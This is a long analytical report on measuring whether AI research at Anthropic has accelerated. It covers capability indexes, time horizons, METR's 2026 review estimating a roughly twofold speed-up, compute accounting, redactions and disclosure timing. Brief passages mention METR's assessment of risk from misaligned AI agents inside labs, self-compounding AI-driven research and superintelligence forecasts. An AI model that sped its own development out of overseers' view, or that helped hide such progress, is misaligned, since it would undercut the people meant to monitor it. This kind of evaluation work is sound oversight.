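Progress may have sped up even if models fail research tests. METR estimated that, in the month Owen and Bye reported their results, Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as before, mostly with AI assisting people. Kirgis and colleagues accept that faster progress may not require agents that can do open-ended research alone. A company could combine agents that are excellent at engineering with people who have good judgement.

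If agents passed, repeatedly matching good human papers on unpublished questions, a company would no longer be limited by how many capable researchers it could hire. Its main constraints would be chips and the length of training runs, and Forethought's simulations suggest that a threefold speed-up would then be easy to reach. A failure is weaker evidence, because such tests can usually be run only on released models, and an internal model might pass months before outsiders can test it.

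## Can benchmark scores reveal a threefold speed-up?

Surveys and trials measure how AI affects people's work. To find out whether the models themselves are improving faster, one can check whether new models' benchmark scores are rising more steeply than before. Single benchmarks saturate too soon for this, and as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, scores on a harder replacement aren't comparable with the old ones. Tracking a long trend therefore requires a capability index.

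### How a capability index is built

Epoch AI's index combines 37 benchmarks, by Todd's count. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates how able each model is and how hard each question is at the same time. In the version that Epoch AI set out for a related mathematics index, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

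The number a describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty succeeds 50 percent of the time. A model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73 percent of the time, and a model two units above it 88 percent. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded answers. The models don't have to take the same tests. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no benchmark in common, but models from the years between can link them through overlapping benchmarks.

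The units are partly a convention. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. This choice doesn't affect the measured size of a speed-up. If the two models scored 100 and 200 instead, every slope would be five times as steep, but the ratio between any two slopes would stay the same. Todd heard that Anthropic had set the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 in its own index, which made its newest models score too high. The mistake affects comparisons with Epoch AI's figures, but not whether Anthropic's line became steeper.

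A more serious assumption is that a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Going from 155 to 156 may take more or less progress than going from 125 to 126. Suppose the longest task a model can handle grows from one hour to two, four and eight hours in successive years. Progress is accelerating if we count hours but steady if we count doublings. A claim that progress is "three times as fast" therefore depends on the scale used.

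Anthropic's version of the index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models and tests link the two sets of data, so Anthropic warns against comparing its scores with the public ones. To look for acceleration, it keeps only the models that set a new record, each at its best settings, and plots their scores against time. It then picks a break date and fits one straight line to the scores before that date and another to the scores after it. The estimated speed-up is the slope of the later line divided by the slope of the earlier one.

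### The Mythos Preview jump

In April 2026, Anthropic used this method in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical document that accompanied the model. It reported a speed-up of between 1.86 and 4.3 times, depending on where it placed the break.

| Model at the break | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
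| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

Someone looking for a tripling could thus find less than a doubling or more than a quadrupling in the same scores. The larger figure depends on just two months, from the release of Opus 4.6 on February 5 to the announcement of Mythos Preview on April 7. A slope of 67.4 points a year amounts to about 11 points in that time. If Anthropic had announced the same model one month later, the slope would have been about 45 points a year and the speed-up 2.9. A two-month delay would have reduced the speed-up to 2.1.

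Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic estimated the error by recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80 percent of the benchmarks. In the June version of the index, Mythos Preview scored 158.9, with a 95 percent range from 156.2 to 162.8. At about 15 points a year, that range covers more than five months of progress.

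Anthropic also removed groups of benchmarks and models to see if the bend remained, and repeated the analysis as of each earlier release date to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. It concluded that its trajectory had bent upwards, but that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method. It was most concerned about the choice of benchmarks, because a different reasonable selection could have given more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths.

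Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above the trend through Opus 4.6, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. The slope of the trend had fallen from 15.7 to 13.6 points a year, probably because Anthropic recalculates every score when it adds new data. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz took Opus 4.7's score as further evidence that Mythos Preview was above trend because of its size.

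Opus 4.7 is some evidence against a general speed-up in methods, since better methods should also improve smaller models. But new methods may take time to spread from one model to another, and there was little time to use Mythos Preview in developing a model announced nine days later. The speed-up calculation uses only record-setting models, so it excludes Opus 4.7, which scored lower than Mythos Preview.

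Claude Mythos 5, released in June, was a better test because it did set a record. According to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), it scored 161.3, which is 2.4 points more than Mythos Preview. That is a rate of about 14 points a year, close to the old slope. Anthropic argued that if AI had begun to speed up its own development in a compounding way, Mythos 5 should have been even further above the old trend. Instead, the line seemed to have shifted upwards once and then continued at its former slope.

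This argument was reasonable but rested on limited data. At twice the old pace, Mythos 5 would have gained about five points in those nine weeks instead of 2.4, and the error range on its score was about four points either way. By autumn the estimates had risen again, and later models made the single jump look like part of a steeper trend. Mowshowitz notes that the system card for Opus 5.5, from about late September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and METR's estimate with internal models included was 1.9.

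### Task length as a second yardstick

METR's best-known measure of progress compares models by how long the tasks they can complete would take human experts, rather than by points. According to Second Thoughts, METR combined sets of tasks ranging from 66 one-step jobs that take one to 30 seconds to problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

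METR originally found that this horizon doubled about every seven months. In early 2026 it updated the measure with longer tasks, and *METR Time Horizons* calculates from the new data that the horizon of models from 2024 and 2025 doubled about every three and a half months. Doublings came twice as often, which raised yearly growth from 3.3-fold to roughly tenfold. Tripling the original pace would mean a doubling every 2.3 months, and tripling the newer pace would mean one about every five weeks.

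The estimates for individual models are very rough, though. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours that METR attributed to limited test data. The upper limit is two doublings above the estimate, or seven months of progress at the recent pace.

The measure also has a ceiling. According to Todd, METR's longest task would take a person 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of 14 hours. A successor would pass 30 hours in about four months at the recent pace, or in less than six weeks at three times that pace. Todd estimated from Anthropic's index that Mythos Preview had a horizon of around 40 hours, which is beyond what the test can measure. In June, METR tried Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper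 limit on the model's abilities, although the results were consistent with progress at roughly the usual rate. Faster progress leaves METR less time to build tasks hard enough to measure new models.

The measured horizon also depends on the required success rate. At 80 percent instead of 50, the horizon of Opus 4.5 was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. One reader of *METR Time Horizons* thought the 80 percent horizons had grown unusually fast up to OpenAI's o3 model, then continued from that higher level at the earlier rate. If that is right, models had become much better at sometimes completing long tasks, but the length of the tasks they could complete reliably was growing no faster than before.

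### Epoch AI's comparison of four measures

Choosing by eye where a trend breaks can produce almost any answer, as the Mythos Preview case shows. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI instead compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the scores available at a past date, used it to predict the next six months of scores, then moved the date forward and repeated the process. It treated the curves that predicted best as the best descriptions of the trend. Epoch AI also left out individual scores, or blocks of them, to see if the ranking of the curves changed.

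Epoch AI applied this method to its own capability index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from a coding benchmark called WeirdML. Progress sped up on only the first three when reasoning models arrived. Several other accelerating curves fitted individual measures nearly as well as separate lines for reasoning and ordinary models did, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate.

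WeirdML showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suspects that companies had not trained their recent models for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the rate of progress hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can easily check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

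Epoch AI's explanation also groups several changes under the phrase "reasoning models". Within a few months, companies began training models to reason at length, did more reinforcement learning, and used more compute for each answer. The scores can't separate the effects of these changes.

### Other reasons for a steeper line

An unusually large training run is the simplest alternative explanation for a sudden rise in scores. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which Todd takes as a sign that it was about five times larger. A company that increases compute this much in one step gets future capabilities early, but can't keep increasing compute at the same rate. Its next models should then improve at the old rate from a higher starting point, as Mythos 5 appeared to do.

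Todd also suggests that Anthropic may just have been catching up. It had lagged on Epoch AI's index, and outside estimates put Mythos Preview roughly on the industry trend. As one of Todd's readers pointed out, these estimates convert Anthropic's own scores to Epoch AI's scale, so they are not independent evidence. But they illustrate that one company can speed up while the best model from any company improves at the usual pace.

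New training methods can speed up progress temporarily. Companies could expand reinforcement learning quickly while it used a small fraction of their compute, but this becomes harder once it uses a large share. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicts that the recent pace of progress will slow in 2026 or 2027.

Anthropic credited human researchers with the gains it could identify behind Mythos Preview. The people involved told Anthropic in interviews that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic called their accounts its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least support in public, because the details were commercially sensitive. In the first weeks of internal use, staff had credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions. When Anthropic followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than staff had thought, or of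 a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified.

Even if AI had caused the April jump, the help would have come from the models before Mythos Preview. A model's effect on research can appear only in its successors' scores, so an index always measures AI's contribution with a delay.

Companies can also raise an index by training for the kinds of tasks it contains. Todd guesses that Anthropic's index has more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, which gives mathematics more weight at the upper end. He would follow Anthropic's index more closely because coding agents matter most for speeding up AI research. However, Anthropic calculates the index, chooses its benchmarks and trains the models, so outsiders would need to see similar gains on tests it had not used during development.

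The index also becomes less reliable when tests are saturated, meaning that the best models answer almost every question correctly. In the formula above, with a equal to 1, improving from 50 to 75 percent correct takes 1.1 units of ability, and so does improving from 97 to 99 percent. On a test of 100 questions, the second improvement is only two more correct answers, so a couple of badly written questions could produce or prevent it. Once most benchmarks are this easy for the best models, the index can miss a real acceleration or show one that didn't happen. Anthropic has lost other evidence in the same way. Mythos 5 passed the thresholds for top human performance on all but one of the company's automated AI research tests, so those tests no longer help to show that a model falls short of Anthropic's risk thresholds.

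Finally, a company can change how soon after training it releases its models. If it cuts the wait from six months to two, its new models appear four months earlier, and the line becomes steeper for a time even though research is no faster. Plotting models by the date their training ended would avoid this, but outsiders rarely know that date. More frequent releases can also look like faster progress, so Epoch AI estimated a score for every day between releases.

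### How long does it take to tell three from two?

Suppose a company's models gained 15 points a year on an index until a known date. A doubling would raise this to 30 points a year and a tripling to 45. The company produces a new best model every two months, roughly as often as Anthropic did between November 2025 and June 2026. How many months of scores would show that the yearly gain had tripled rather than doubled? The calculation is illustrative but assumes a realistic amount of noise.

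The error ranges for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 correspond to a typical error of about two points per score. Models also scatter around the trend because they differ in size and purpose, so the actual error may be closer to three or four points. The tests also have faults. In June, Anthropic discovered that one of its coding tests had run on different types of processor. When it repeated the test on identical hardware, Mythos Preview's result was 43 percent higher.

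The uncertainty of a slope depends on this noise and on how far apart in time the models are:

standard error of the slope = noise / √(sum of squared distances from the average date)

With noise of three points, six models over ten months give a standard error of 4.3 points a year, so the 95 percent range extends 8.4 points in either direction. If the company's true rate is 45 points a year, this range will usually exclude 30. With only three models over four months, the range extends 25 points in either direction, which is too wide to support any conclusion.

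The table gives the time needed for about an 80 percent chance of ruling out a doubling if the pace has tripled. The last column accounts for uncertainty about the old pace, assuming the company estimated that pace from eight earlier models over two years.

| Noise per score | Months needed if the old pace is known exactly | Months needed if the old pace is an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6 | 8 |
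| 3 points | 10 | 10 |
| 4 points | 12 | 16 |

Telling a tripling from no change is much easier and would take four to six months if the old pace is known. More frequent scores help only modestly. With noise of three points, scoring a new model every month instead of every two months would shorten the wait from ten months to eight.

The calculation is optimistic in two ways. It assumes that the errors are independent, although one bad choice of benchmarks can produce errors in the same direction for several models. It also assumes that the date of the change is known, but people choose the date after seeing the scores and are likely to pick one that makes the change look large. METR had about a year of scores for Anthropic, and its 95 percent interval still reached 2.8.

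Waiting for better data also gives the company time to advance further. With noise of three points, a company that had tripled its pace would make two and a half years' worth of progress at its old pace before its scores were likely to rule out a doubling.

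## What did outside examiners find inside Anthropic?

METR's examination of Anthropic is the fullest attempt so far to check from the inside whether AI development has sped up. METR asked whether the company's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

METR's review ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people, which over eleven weeks comes to roughly half a year of one person's work. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to METR's own text, translated into German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic also provided measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning,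 compute figures for each area of training, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free AI use, mostly for analysing the data.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic supplied the scores for those models, so METR could question the company's analysis but had less opportunity to check the scores by testing the models itself.

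There were good reasons to expect a small effect. Research gets harder over time and depends partly on compute, so METR reasoned that a clear acceleration would probably require some other input to grow very fast.

### The estimates

METR's main result is that Anthropic's capability index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The commenter dprkay (2026), who redrew METR's chart, gives the recent trend in *dprkay's Shortform* as about 29 points a year, which would make the earlier trend about 15 points a year.

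The interval reflects how far the scores scatter around the lines under one method of analysis. METR also tried other methods, which gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Rodriguez, in *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, explains that METR varied the statistical methods and benchmarks and left out certain models, and that almost every version still gave a speed-up of around two. The ends of the range are therefore outliers.

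METR's overall judgement was also a doubling, though it would not be surprised by a true figure closer to 1.3 or to 3. The judgement also draws on interviews and internal data, so that range is not a statistical interval. Most of the METR staff on the project agreed with the judgement, but some disagreement remained.

When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4. If recent progress was about equally fast in both analyses, the best models across the industry had earlier been gaining about 21 points a year while Anthropic's gained 15. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would make its later gains look too fast and bring the true speed-up closer to 1.4. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. In that case, the rivals' scores would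 exaggerate the industry's earlier progress, and it would be better to compare Anthropic with its own past. Rodriguez presents the first possibility as Anthropic catching up with its competitors. A company that is catching up can speed up without help from AI, since it already knows better methods exist.

All of these figures cover well-specified tasks, and messier work may have improved less. Naam finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that from June to October, the length of real research tasks OpenAI's agents could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts implied. Naam could not make the same comparison for Anthropic, which has released less data of this kind. But benchmarks can also understate progress. According to Rodriguez, METR points out that AI's mathematics scores have not accelerated much, even though AI is now solving problems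 that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### How METR reached 80 percent

Anthropic's compute, staff and data were already growing before October 2025, and that growth is part of the old trend. These inputs could explain a steeper trend only if at least one of them started to grow faster.

METR is confident that training compute does not explain the rise from 15 to 29 points a year. As a rough calculation, suppose that compute used to triple every year and supplied half of the 15 points. To raise the total to 29 on its own, it would have had to supply 21.5 points a year instead of 7.5, which means growing more than twentyfold a year. Anyone with the company's compute records would notice growth that fast.

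Other causes are harder to exclude. METR thinks non-AI factors probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Rodriguez says hiring, new data and a research breakthrough may have started it but cannot explain why it has lasted. Some of Anthropic's staff gave such factors more weight. Of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report, dprkay counts two who brought up hiring; one ranked it first among the causes and the other in the top two. A third researcher favoured a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted.

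The published evidence for AI as the main cause comes largely from staff. METR reports that interviews and surveys suggested AI was doubling the pace of capability progress, though METR found the responses hard to interpret. One researcher said promising directions had emerged because people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

Rodriguez adds that the line steepened in October 2025, around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. But a model's help with research shows up only later, in its successors' scores, so this new ability can't have contributed much to the models released that autumn. The timing fits better with METR's view that something else started the acceleration and AI became the main cause afterwards. AI's role certainly grew during 2026, when Claude began to lead a sizeable share of Anthropic's research.

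METR guesses that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. This figure is a judgement by people who had seen the data rather than the result of a published formula, and Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons behind it.

The 80 percent is a share of the extra speed. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI supplies 0.8 of the extra 1. That is 40 percent of all current progress, and without it the company would still be moving at 1.2 times its old pace. The amount AI adds also depends on the size of the speed-up. With the same 80 percent share, AI would add 0.24 to the old pace if the true speed-up were 1.3, and 1.6 if it were 3.

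METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that ETV Bharat reproduced. Staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assistance, although there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. AI could still be causing most of the acceleration, because people who have the important ideas can test many more of them if agents do the rest of the work.

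### Compute for experiments

METR's confident statement about compute concerns training, but researchers also need chips for experiments. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, had examined the public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but became convinced that progress had sped up. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, published three weeks after METR's result, Tadepalli (2026) still argued that AI deserves less than half of the credit for the speed-up.

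The argument uses Greenblatt's rule for combining labour and research compute. Suppose AI makes researchers four times as productive. They now have four times as many ideas to test, so chips for experiments become more valuable, and a sensible company quadruples those too. Software progress becomes four times as fast:

4^0.55 × 4^0.45 ≈ 2.1 × 1.9 ≈ 4

Labour accounts for 55 percent of the explained acceleration and compute for 45 percent. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, applies this split to METR's 80 percent. By this calculation, 44 percent of the total acceleration is due to AI, 36 percent is due to research compute, and 20 percent is unexplained. The summary also quotes an Anthropic researcher who felt limited only by ideas and compute, no longer by code.

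Tadepalli assumes that each additional chip costs the company the same, but Anthropic must buy scarce chips or take them from training and customers. The faster the cost rises with each added chip, the fewer chips a sensible company would add and the more of the acceleration would be due to AI. According to Barlark, AI's share would return to 80 percent if the cost of extra compute rose about 2.5 times with each doubling. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic was simply slow to move chips into research, because it would then have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a whole year. But outsiders don't know how much research compute Anthropic added.

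The two percentages may also suit different questions. If Anthropic added chips because AI had made its researchers faster, AI indirectly caused the acceleration from those chips too. In that case, the larger share is the right estimate of how much of the acceleration would not have happened without the company's agents. Tadepalli's smaller share is more useful for predicting the effect of a limit on research compute, and Tadepalli takes it as an argument for such limits.

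Faster growth in research compute would also make METR's doubling easier to reconcile with modest estimates of uplift. If software accounted for half of earlier progress, software has to improve 2.8 times as fast for overall progress to reach 1.9 times its old rate. Under Greenblatt's rule, this takes a 6.5-fold uplift if research compute stays on its old path, but a 2.8-fold uplift if research compute grows in step. The second figure is close to what Kwa derived from Anthropic's code output. Cotra's estimate of a roughly tenfold uplift assumes that compute did not grow faster.

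### Other ways to draw the line

In the strongest objection Rodriguez had seen, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that if the much bigger training run behind Mythos brought a one-off jump, progress since then has been only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

dprkay tried something similar with the scores on METR's chart and got a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Researchers need time to make use of a new model, so dprkay also tried starting the steeper line ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, which gave 1.69.

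| Analysis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 |
| METR, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, all developers' models | 1.4 |
| Ord, with a jump at Mythos | about 1.4 |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| dprkay, with a jump and a ten-week delay | 1.69 |

The acceleration remains in all of these analyses, though the evidence against a single jump comes mainly from the unreleased models. dprkay accepts that METR's data rule out a jump alone, but finds that a jump followed by a milder acceleration fits them quite well.

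Two of the internal models, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, may not provide evidence fully independent of the public models. Each has the same date as a public model and scores only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. dprkay takes each pair to be different versions of the same underlying model. If so, an unusually good or bad pre-training run would affect both scores in the pair.

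The public version of METR's finding on training compute doesn't fully answer Ord. Compute could have grown at a steady rate over the whole period even if one model received an unusually large share of it. dprkay points out that if Mythos Preview was on the usual compute trend, the weaker Opus 4.7 and 4.8 must have been well below it. Otherwise it is hard to see why Mythos Preview was so much better.

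One trend in the smaller models does suggest that the gains have spread. With the Mythos models excluded, dprkay's recent line rises by 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos line. This can't last long, because the smaller models would overtake the larger ones. dprkay suspects that Anthropic has been training the smaller models on Mythos outputs, which would let them catch up quickly for a while.

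The blogger nostalgebraist raises a different objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, arguing that Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning about a year after OpenAI did. The industry's best score began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and OpenAI accounted for almost all of that change. Anthropic's own scores began to rise faster only in late 2025, again by a factor of about two, and this is visible in Epoch AI's public index without any internal models. If coding agents had caused a second acceleration, one might expect the industry to be moving at four times its original pace by now, but each company has doubled its pace only once.

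This explanation fits the smaller speed-up for all developers and METR's own view that non-AI factors mattered in late 2025. It also weakens the argument that a breakthrough could not explain a lasting acceleration, because OpenAI's pace rose before coding agents were good enough to be the cause, and then stayed high. The compute finding is also consistent with it, since a company can move compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster. METR had compute figures for each area of training and could have looked for such a shift, but readers of the public report cannot.

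### What the redactions leave

AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic had not redacted. Rodriguez adds that, according to METR, the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That is a fair defence of METR's judgement, but outsiders cannot test it without seeing the evidence.

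Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing their content. Mowshowitz notes that the analysis of bottlenecks is also missing. Cotra, who works at METR, had not seen the unredacted report either.

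Readers can redraw the lines through the published scores, as dprkay did, and check the public index for the same bend. They cannot confirm the scores of the unreleased models, the growth of training compute or the reasons for the 80 percent. The public therefore has moderately good evidence that Anthropic sped up, but has to take the cause largely on trust. METR concedes that its report does not make the evidence transparent and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

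Publishing all the hidden evidence might not settle the dispute. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

METR read both the public and the private version of Anthropic's August risk report and found a difference that no one without that access could have found. It concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The public version put the speed-up below two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

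Anthropic did not dispute METR's estimate. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. In his statement, reproduced by ETV Bharat, he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and promised a report with the company's own analysis. His agreement makes it less likely that METR badly misread the data, but it is not a second measurement because he was judging largely the same evidence.

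### Will the acceleration compound?

Some readers focused more on what might follow the doubling than on the doubling itself. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. She considers METR's report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years.

Rodriguez describes a version of this in which the company makes two years of progress in one year, the next two years' worth in six months, then the same amount in three months, and again in six weeks. In less than two years, it would make eight years of progress at the old pace. Greenblatt, who had expected much less acceleration in 2026, said the report made superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely. Shlegeris now gives about a one in three chance that companies build it within the next year.

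The extrapolation holds only if AI is the main cause of the present speed-up and its contribution keeps growing faster than research gets harder. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute over the next 12 months, but its understanding changed several times during the assessment and it was not confident in this conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues had estimated, from very uncertain inputs, that the loop was still far too weak to sustain itself.

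nostalgebraist's explanation leads to a different forecast. If Anthropic made a one-time change in how it trains models, its index should keep rising at about 29 points a year or slow down. A line that became much steeper again in 2027 would count heavily against that view. A straight line would be less informative, because AI might have to help more each year just to hold the pace steady.

dprkay thinks the line may already have steepened again. On this reading, progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. Anyone who fits a single straight line to the whole year would miss such a change.

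### What the same method would need to show for a tripling

METR's 2026 estimate does not establish a threefold speed-up. The interval for the index has an upper end of 2.8, and in its broader judgement METR says only that a figure of 3 would not surprise it.

Suppose METR repeated the assessment and measured a slope of 45 points a year, three times the old slope. With proportionally the same uncertainty as in 2026, the 95 percent interval would run from about 2.4 to 4.4 times the old slope, which excludes a doubling. But if other ways of doing the analysis moved the result by the same proportions as in 2026, their estimates would run from 1.7 to 4.6, and the lowest would fall below a doubling. Including all developers would give 2.2. The finding would be convincing only if nearly every reasonable analysis stayed well above two, including those that allow for a jump when one model is unusually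 large.

The faster pace would also have to last. If a company ran at twice its old pace for nine months and then at three times its old pace for three months, its average for the year would be 2.25 times the old pace. METR would then report something close to a doubling, even though the company had already tripled its pace.

For AI by itself to have tripled the pace, the total speed-up would have to be more than threefold. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration, the company would have to be moving at 3.5 times its old pace for AI's contribution to equal twice the old pace, which is the increase a tripling requires. If AI accounts for 44 percent, Tadepalli's figure, the company would have to be moving about 5.5 times as fast as before. METR would also have to measure the growth of research compute, which could explain a large part of a tripling even if training compute followed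 its earlier trend.

The compute figures for each area of training could be better evidence of what caused a speed-up than any overall index, because agents help more in some areas than in others. If progress had sped up most in the areas where agents did the most, and compute and staff had grown at similar rates in every area, it would be hard to attribute the difference to anything but AI.

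## Why might such work stay undisclosed while it happens?

Secrecy about AI research is usually partial. Anthropic kept most of METR's best evidence private, but the public still learned that the company had sped up and roughly by how much. A company whose pace had tripled might hide this on purpose, tell only an evaluator or a government office, announce the speed-up but withhold the data, or fail to notice it.

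### Four kinds of silence

A company can only conceal what it knows, so an investigator who suspected concealment would look for a dated internal estimate and compare it with what the company was telling outsiders at the time. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain knowingly conceals its progress. METR reported no such concealment at Anthropic.

When a company shares confidential information with an evaluator, their agreement determines how much of it the public learns. METR worked under several sets of terms in 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions that METR noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's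 Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic could also redact material from the study of acceleration, but not secretly.

A veto is potentially a more serious restriction than redaction, because readers of a redacted report know that something is missing but might never hear of a report the company blocked. What evaluators learn also depends on what they ask for. According to Brinsa, METR worked from records and interviews at Anthropic and did not request access to try the unreleased models.

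A company can also publish a conclusion without the evidence for it. Outsiders can hold the company to its statement, but they can't check it. Anthropic's February risk report had this weakness, so METR needed other evidence before it accepted the conclusion about automated research. METR expected the company to revise the public version after the review.

Finally, the company may not know that its AI development has sped up. Most of the available measures detect a speed-up only after it has happened, and with realistic noise in the scores, telling a tripling from no change takes four to six months. The company may also choose not to find out. If it runs no surveys, keeps no capability index and never compares its forecasts with its results, it can truthfully say that it has no evidence of a speed-up. One way to judge such a claim is to check whether the company carefully measures everything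 else that affects its costs.

The same acceleration can pass through several of these stages. Suppose a company's pace triples in January, but nobody is sure of it until May, when researchers tell the leadership and an outside evaluator. In July the company publishes a single figure, and it never releases the data. The public learns of the acceleration six months after it began, but the company knowingly withheld it for only the last two.

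### What Anthropic disclosed, and when

Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in mid-August 2026. The table of contents mentions Model 2, which had finished training in July and was one of the three unreleased models in METR's later assessment. Readers could learn that the model existed within weeks of the end of its training. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that the company said AI assistance was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

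METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and Anthropic thought it more likely too high than too low. Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

The public statement accurately gave Anthropic's best guess, but it left out how close that guess was to two and how unsure the company was. The difference between 1.9 and 2.1 would rarely matter in a noisy estimate, but it did here because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling of the pace. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

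In its review, published on November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, however, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed it by then.

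Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its business risks in a prospectus. Zinner compared three versions of one paragraph. On October 26, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On November 2, it added that this had already happened, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold.

On November 9 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. It wrote in the system card that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day it amended the prospectus again and declared that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models."

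The statements of November 9 and 10 are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The policy's allowance for expected doublings is sensible when benchmark evidence lags behind the research.

However, an expectation is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen the company's forecasts for a future model but could not share them because of the redactions. Anthropic also deleted an earlier statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. When Zinner wrote two days later, neither the company's newsroom nor its policy page carried a separate announcement, so anyone who followed Anthropic's news but not its securities filings could easily have missed its most important statement about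 acceleration that year.

### Anthropic's reasons for the redactions

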